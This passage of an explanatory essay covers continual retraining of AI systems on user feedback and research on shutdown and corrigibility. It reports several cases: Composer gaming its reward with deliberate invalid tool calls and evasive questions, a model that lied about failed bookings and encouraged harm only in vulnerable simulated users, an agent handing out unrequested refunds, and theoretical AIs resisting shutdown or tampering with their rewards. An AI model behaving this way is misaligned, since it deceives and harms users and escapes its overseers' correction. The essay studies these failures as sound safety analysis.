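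The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, and three of those people died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to give users' approval a high weight.

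Users have some control over how ChatGPT treats them. They can give it standing instructions, for example to criticise their ideas, or choose one of the personalities OpenAI has added. These settings do not change how OpenAI weighs everyone's ratings in training.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, updates its models much more often. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

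0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Each cycle has five steps:

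1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from people using the current version.
2. Its software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust the model weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
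5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, which then produces the data for the next cycle.

The whole process takes only about five hours, partly because this kind of training works best on data from the model it is adjusting. After an update, the older data shows how users reacted to a model that behaved differently, and training on it makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

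In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, 100 dissatisfied messages would become about 97. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable such small gains are. Whether an edit stays in the code is also an imperfect measure of its quality, because a security flaw can go unnoticed for months.

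Most users react to an edit within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, feedback will arrive less often, and it will be harder to tell which of many steps prompted it. Cursor added written feedback to the training of a later version, Composer 2.5, partly for this reason.

### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer makes tool calls, which are instructions to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor's training originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because the example was then discarded and Composer avoided a negative reward.

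Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't directly penalize broken calls, because they are discarded from the data, so broken calls become a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

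The second loophole involved clarifying questions. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward included no incentive to stop asking, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but did not publish the new formula.

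Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns zero. This is intentional, because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer only asks questions. A small penalty for each question would discourage useful questions as well as evasive ones. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options in a single decision, and value a question by how much the answer could improve what the agent does next. They also warn that a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that an agent is helping.

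### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, while real programmers have work to finish and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it produces a better model by definition.

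Real users can reveal that a model is cheating, provided that somebody looks at more than the reward. In the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, users preferred the faulty version, HH, and came back to it more often, so their reactions made it look better instead of exposing the fault. Many users complained publicly as soon as OpenAI released it, which helped expose the fault, but the training reward did not count complaints made in words. Cursor likewise found its second loophole by monitoring the editing rate separately from the reward.

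The argument for retraining on users' reactions is stronger for programming than for conversation, because code that crashes annoys its user at once, while unearned praise is pleasant to read. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, suggests that OpenAI's problem with sycophancy was not unusual. It classified about one conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the assistant sycophantically confirmed what the user already believed. The classification measures potential, not proven harm. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of potential more favourably, so a company that trained on these ratings would reward some of the conversations it should most want to prevent.

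Meta ran into a related problem with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The researchers found that user signals, such as thumbs-up ratings and whether a user kept chatting, stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used these two signals only to help select training examples, and took the main reward from a model that predicted trained annotators' preferences.

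Version 12 still went wrong in the live test, where a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard on an imperfect reward. They now treat a reward-model win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning sign. This guards against a model that exploits errors in the reward model, but offers little protection against flattery that users actually enjoy, because the goal is still engagement, as it is for a ranked feed.

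### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training could produce extreme flattery that affected only a few people, rather than the mild flattery of everyone that a company might accept. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model that had already undergone safety training, on feedback from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, they retrained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then used the retrained model to start the next round.

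In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for users tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage these acts when users rewarded it for doing so.

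Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the therapy users respond in this way, while the rest rated sound advice highly. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. This may be partly because of how the method selected its examples. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) explains that each round kept only the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations. About three of the 160 would involve a vulnerable user, so if encouraging those users earned top ratings, their conversations could make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

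Several safeguards failed or made the problem harder to see:

- Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy but improved the model's scores on safety tests.
- A second language model that filtered out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. The assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.
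- On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original.

The users in the experiment were simulated, and the background information described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that description. They also found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Llama 3 8B.

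Later results are more mixed. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with simulated users, half of whom were vulnerable. The training method compared several replies to the same prompt, so it could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited vulnerable users more in the settings for general advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

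Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to the cues in each setting. Larger models responded better to an explicit reason for caution, such as being told to act as a therapist, but they were also better at detecting from a message's tone that the user wanted approval. Mid-sized models without safety training did badly in the therapy setting, so size alone did not protect users. The researchers also could not predict the harm from the models' first replies. Three models of different sizes began by treating both groups alike, and one of them ended up worse than the smallest models. A company that retrains on feedback would therefore need to test the model again after retraining, in each setting where people use it.

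Users can also exploit this training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a real conversation in which a user praised a model for a reply that broke its safety rules. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that users who can only rate replies can change what a model tells everyone else. In Williams and colleagues' study, by contrast, the model manipulated the people who supplied its reward, which theorists study as a kind of reward tampering.

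### The case for learning after release

A company could avoid these problems by not training on live use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has a drawback too, because the world a system works in keeps changing. Users' goals shift, new situations arise, equipment wears out, and the system's own actions change what it faces next. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually fails while one that keeps learning continues to work. They conclude that a system should keep learning whenever it still receives a reward signal and cannot realistically reach the best possible policy.

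Their strongest real example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using live results to update how it matches drivers to riders. Engineers tested the learning system by repeatedly switching between it and the old one. With the learning system, drivers completed millions more rides a year, adding over $30 million in annual revenue, and pickup times improved.

Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly. They reply that its behaviour will get worse as the world changes unless people step in and retrain it, which has its own risks. This is a good argument against testing a system once and leaving it alone for years, but a weaker one against periodic retraining with human approval, which also keeps a system up to date. They object that people then decide when and how the system changes, but after the GPT-4o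 update many would consider that an advantage.

They also limit their argument to reward signals that people can trust. A completed ride is close to what Lyft and its passengers want, but a thumbs-up may reward flattery. Behdin and colleagues list a recommender that changes its users' tastes as another reason for continual learning, but adapting to a change the system caused could push users further in the same direction.

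### Testing and reversing frequent updates

OpenAI needed a weekend of live use to recognise what was wrong with its update. Cursor could release nine versions of Composer in 48 hours. Its automatic tests can detect a sudden loss of coding ability, but a harm that takes days to appear may already be in several later versions by the time anyone notices it. Simulated tests can also miss problems because a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and behave differently there, as Federico Cassano of Cursor explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

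Small losses in safety can also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each version of a system follows its safety rules 1% less well than the last, the total loss after 50 versions is about 40% (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). At one version every five hours, that would take about ten and a half days. The calculation is hypothetical, and real updates may improve safety as well as reduce it. But it shows why a company should compare each version with a fixed earlier one as well as with the version just before it.

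Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring a learning system continually and keeping a fallback policy ready. They also suggest treating saved models as evolving rather than versioned, which would make rollback difficult unless the company still kept dated copies. Restoring an old model also doesn't fix the reward that led to the problem. If Cursor had gone back to a version of Composer from before the broken tool calls and kept the same reward, the next few training cycles could have taught the model to make them again.

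### Updating the memory and leaving the model alone

An agent can also learn without any change to its model weights, by writing notes and consulting them later. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this by having an agent attempt each of 97 simulated banking requests four times. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule for handling similar situations, and it could search these rules during later conversations. It could not save anything mid-conversation, to prevent it from storing a confident mistake before learning the outcome.

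Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory. It reached 10.3% when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received the correct solution after a failure. With such corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Gains in everyday use could well be smaller, because the feedback in these tests was always accurate, the same requests recurred, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

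One drawback of retraining, they say, is that every change to the model weights requires a new round of safety tests. Leaving the weights fixed avoids those tests, but new notes in an agent's memory can change its behaviour too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings. The agent began offering refunds that nobody had requested. The shift could be abrupt, because a particular incident could set it off. The agent was gaming its ratings without any further training, and a test of the model with an empty memory would have missed this behaviour.

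A better test would include the agent's notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures how often agents carry out harmful requests before and after they build up a memory, while the underlying model stays the same. A company could repeat this test regularly with its own agent's current notes. *ANCHOR* (2026) instead tests a separate language model as a supervisor meant to keep a self-changing system on course.

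Rollback is easier with notes than with model weights, because people can read a rule and delete it. They can also stop the agent from writing new rules while it keeps using the old ones. Tablan and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which each model read the notes the other had written. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's notes, better than with its own. Sharing notes would also spread a bad rule to every agent that reads them.

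The memory system merges similar rules and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so the bad rule's effects may remain in other rules after it is deleted, unless the system records where each rule came from. Restoring a complete earlier copy of the notes would remove all of these effects, but also every useful lesson the agent had learned since.

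## Designs for agents that accept interruption and correction

People can correct a learning system by stopping it, overriding it or changing its objective. If the system keeps learning during these interventions, they become part of its data, and it may learn to avoid them. The heated room had a mild version of this problem when an overnight override led the adaptation loop to raise the gain. An agent is a system that chooses actions to increase a reward. For more than a decade, theorists have looked for designs that give agents no reason to resist or provoke such interventions. Their evidence is mostly theorems and small simulations.

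*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person interrupted the robot only to protect it from the rain, but in doing so changed its task.

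An agent can also learn to seek interruptions. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, when shutdown fixes the total reward at zero, an agent benefits from preventing shutdown if it expects a positive total and from switching itself off if it expects a negative one.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When an operator presses the button, the agent switches with probability θ from its learned policy to a separate interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. The probability θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training. They call an agent safely interruptible if, under some such schedule for θ, its learned policy still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

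Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. After every action, they move its estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

If an operator forces the agent's next action, Q-learning's target does not change, because it uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa's target uses the value of the forced action, so the agent learns that situations in which people interrupt it are worth less.

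Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the consequence with an example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. One course of action earns 1 point at every step but passes through a situation in which an operator can force a move that earns 0. Another earns 0.9 at every step and avoids that situation. Without interruptions, the first is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75. Q-learning still values the first at 2 and chooses it, whereas Sarsa learns the lower value and switches to the second, where it cannot be interrupted.

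Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When an operator forces an action, the modified version, Safe-Sarsa, performs it but updates the table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. These methods are also not safely interruptible without modification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that a simple modification sometimes fixes this, but Orseau and Armstrong left open whether one always can.

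The proof also requires the agent to ignore some presses of the button, because if people always interrupt it in a situation, it never learns the value of that situation. Under one permitted schedule, the agent obeys a press with probability θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, it ignores about 14% of presses after a thousand steps and 7% after a million, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but slows its exploration. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) criticises the need for a slow schedule and adds that an agent still loses reward if an interruption ends the training run. It proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it appears to keep earning reward, which works only while the simulation is convincing.

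The result also assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any one of them to any other, and that it never stops exploring. A robot that can fall off a cliff violates the second condition. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct and that only the interruptions distort it. They proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down.

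Designing an agent to act as if no interruption will come can also be a mistake. If a warehouse switches its robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down what it is carrying before then. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns about its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats an interruption as useful information. The paper's robot tries to maximise the value of its actions to a human but is unsure what that value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

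Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

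which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The same calculation for a more confident robot gives these results:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot should defer to a human only if the human errs less often than the robot would by going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. A robot that is certain of the outcome gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*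 (2025) similarly finds that when a human who is not fully rational sends the robot a signal about their preferences, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But they also model people as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value U with probability

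1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β is larger for a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human lets through an action worth −10 about 12% of the time, but one worth −30 only 0.25% of the time.

The robot's incentive to defer weakens as it becomes more confident, but more slowly if a mistake would be very harmful. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 otherwise. Acting at once is worth −0.1 on average, so even a robot that is 99% confident should defer to anyone who errs less than about half the time.

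Designers who make a robot less certain so that it will accept interruption may also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value for the human. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests that the trade-off gets worse as the robot's work gets more complex.

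### When the robot has learned enough, or learned wrong

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what the human wants and then decide. If it could learn this perfectly, this strategy would be worth 6 in the example above, while deferring to a human who sometimes errs is worth 6 − 10e.

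Critics have extended this point in an argument about "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes the argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and describes it as a response to the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. An AI that is uncertain about human values can learn more by observing people, but once it has learned all it can, it no longer gains by deferring to them. An AI that foresees this may avoid being shut down now in order to act on its better knowledge later.

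Defenders reply that if the AI has learned people's values correctly, its refusal does no harm, because it does what they want anyway. They see a danger only if it has learned the wrong values, for example because its starting assumptions ruled out the right ones. Critics answer that an off switch is meant for this case, and that a designer who could rule it out would have little need for the switch. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can write starting assumptions broad enough to include what people value. A more modest defence is that an AI with a lot left to learn would still defer while it learns, so uncertainty could be a useful temporary safeguard.

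*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to follow human orders. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The orders can teach the robot the value of θ, but they can't correct the formula, because the robot treats it as certain.

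In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would lose value. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This earns 1 in the 90% of games where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot causes losses again if it can take a route where the command is unavailable.

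One suggested safeguard is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period and check how well its model predicts them. Carey replies that the check fails if the software records two different actions as the same one, because its predictions then look perfect. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Data-centre cooling already has an override of this general kind, which lets operators leave AI control at any time. Carey also requires that the agent have no incentive to remove or damage the module and some small incentive to keep it. These conditions are much harder to meet for an agent that can plan.

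### Corrigibility and the price of indifference

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

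Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to deceive people, and they study the problem with a simple shutdown button. They reject simply adding a penalty for deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive would still gain by misleading people in ways the penalty's definition missed. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

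A designer might give the agent one score for its normal work and another for shutting down once somebody presses the button. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the agent will accept a cost of up to 7 to prevent a certain press. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference, a method due to Armstrong, removes both incentives by compensating the agent:

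score if pressed = shutdown score + (expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score)

On average, the agent now gets the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will shut down when told to and will not give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

They also found two serious failures. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation rises to 10 as well. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm and be switched off after tails. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would have a reason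 to remove it.

The other failure is that an agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it will not give up even a tiny amount of utility to include this feature. Carey found a similar weakness in a naive version of indifference. The agent allowed shutdown when avoiding the button slightly reduced its utility, but avoided the button when doing so slightly increased it.

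*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for the shutdown problem throughout a broad class of environments. These environments include an action that switches the agent off for good and another that replaces all its later rewards with a very high constant. A single reward could still meet the requirements in a particular environment, and so could a design that does not reduce everything to one number.

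Other researchers have narrowed the problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button and not to try to prevent or cause a press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirements to specified circumstances and allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown, because doing so could be right if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. This makes the problem easier, but on its own it would also permit the arm that presses the button after tails.

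In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go much further and propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would have less reason to gather power, and its attempts to reach its shutdown button could warn people that it had acquired dangerous abilities. It might also threaten or manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

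*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops the warning into an informal theorem. The AI runs in an inner sandbox inside a stronger outer one, and can press its shutdown button once it breaks out of the inner sandbox. If it always becomes able to break out before it becomes dangerous, it will shut itself down in time. This requires that designers anticipate every dangerous ability, that the AI's abilities don't jump suddenly, and that the AI really pursues shutdown. People must also heed the warning instead of just restarting the AI. This last condition is partly a matter of governance, and no choice of reward can guarantee it.

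### Reward tampering and judging plans by the present reward

An agent can also undermine correction by interfering with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. An agent can change the reward function, by altering its code or influencing the feedback that trains it, or change the information the function receives, as the heating policy did with the lamp. A social media feed that changes its users' preferences to earn more clicks may be a related case.

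They illustrate the first form with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function to give +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch these values between +1 and −1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it receives a reward of 2, although the intended reward is 0.

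Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that they trace to Schmidhuber, in which the agent judges plans by its present reward function:

ordinary agent: add up the score of each future state under the reward function in force at that time

current-reward agent: add up the score of each future state under the reward function in force now

Setting both values to +1 no longer makes a plan look better, because the agent goes on scoring it by the old values. But the agent might still resist correction. While it favours rocks, it can predict that after a correction it would start clearing rocks away to make room for diamonds, which its present function scores badly. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether it takes such later changes into account:

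| How the agent plans | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the present reward, allowing for how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present reward, as though a correction would not change its later actions | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

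Only the last agent does what the user wants. It plans as though all its later actions will serve the current reward, much as a safely interruptible agent learns as though nobody will interrupt it again. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave this way and that some versions of Sarsa may behave like the agent that avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues note that Orseau and Armstrong defined a property of learning without specifying the incentives it gives an agent.

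An agent that doesn't resist changes to its reward function also has no reason to protect the function from accidents. If someone changed it by mistake, the agent would pursue the new one. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if other people could inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it was cooperative.

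The agent can also treat the user's corrections as evidence about the reward they intended, as the robot in the off-switch game does. On the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to them as early as it can. But an agent that wants more information could seek it in harmful ways, and Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcibly interrogates its user. The approach also relies on a correct model of how people give feedback, so it is open to Carey's objection. In a variant, the agent pursues the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy.

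Judging plans by the current reward function would not have stopped the heating policy from using the lamp. The policy changed only the thermometer reading, not the reward function, so the current function still scores the plan with the lamp higher. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own remedy.

### MONA: approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with both forms of tampering by limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA instead uses

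reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be later, before anyone sees its results. So the agent can learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the agent chooses an action, training gives it no incentive to influence any later state or reward. It therefore gains nothing by disabling a switch that somebody might press later, unless the overseer approves of disabling it.

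The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test cases earned reward for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests, even though both methods used the same scores. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it learned.

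Another setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step, and the run ends when a camera sees a box go in. Ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If delivering one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to deliver both takes 25, the agent earns 0.9 for one box and 1.75 for two. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera earns no credit for the second box, so the agent has to rely on the overseer's approval, which guides it towards delivering a single box.

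The method fails if approval depends on results. In the third setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from its summaries. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary, the tone of the summaries began to vary with the applicant's nationality, and the decisions followed the tone. A company that based approval on whether users kept an agent's edits would also be using results, so MONA's guarantee would not apply.

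MONA also cannot stop an agent from gaming its reward in a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in one reply, as GPT-4o did. Developers might also bring back the behaviour that MONA removes if they choose among MONA-trained agents by their long-term results, because selection favoured long-term strategies even in Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners.

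The method probably also reduces performance, since the overseer may reject a good plan it doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer judge, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

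Heath (2026) re-examined the camera experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The headline figures come from data the original team had released, not from new training runs. The ordinary agent exploited the camera (blocking it and scoring twice) 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never exploited the camera and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath also reran a simpler version that computes the best policy directly. These checks support the original result in this one small environment, but they do not independently replicate the full training.

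Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal overseer, which already knew the right behaviour, with simple models that had learned to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best of these runs showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to cheat by getting two in, so the lack of cheating may only mean the agent had not learned much.

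## Rules for systems that change after approval

A regulator that approves a medical device has usually reviewed tests of one version of it. That approval provides little evidence about a later version that has learned from new data. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms, which do not change after sales begin, from algorithms that keep learning in use. The FDA noted that the latter may give a different output from the cleared version for the same input.

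Requiring a new application for every significant change solves this problem but delays improvements, including fixes for known faults. A locked algorithm can gradually become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this slow decline because it is not a reportable event.

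The United States and the European Union have reached similar compromises, in which a company describes future changes in advance and has them assessed together with the original product. In effect, the assessment then covers part of the adaptation loop as well as the inner loop. These rules do not cover most consumer software, so no regulator had to approve the GPT-4o update or any of Cursor's frequent new versions.

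### The predetermined change control plan

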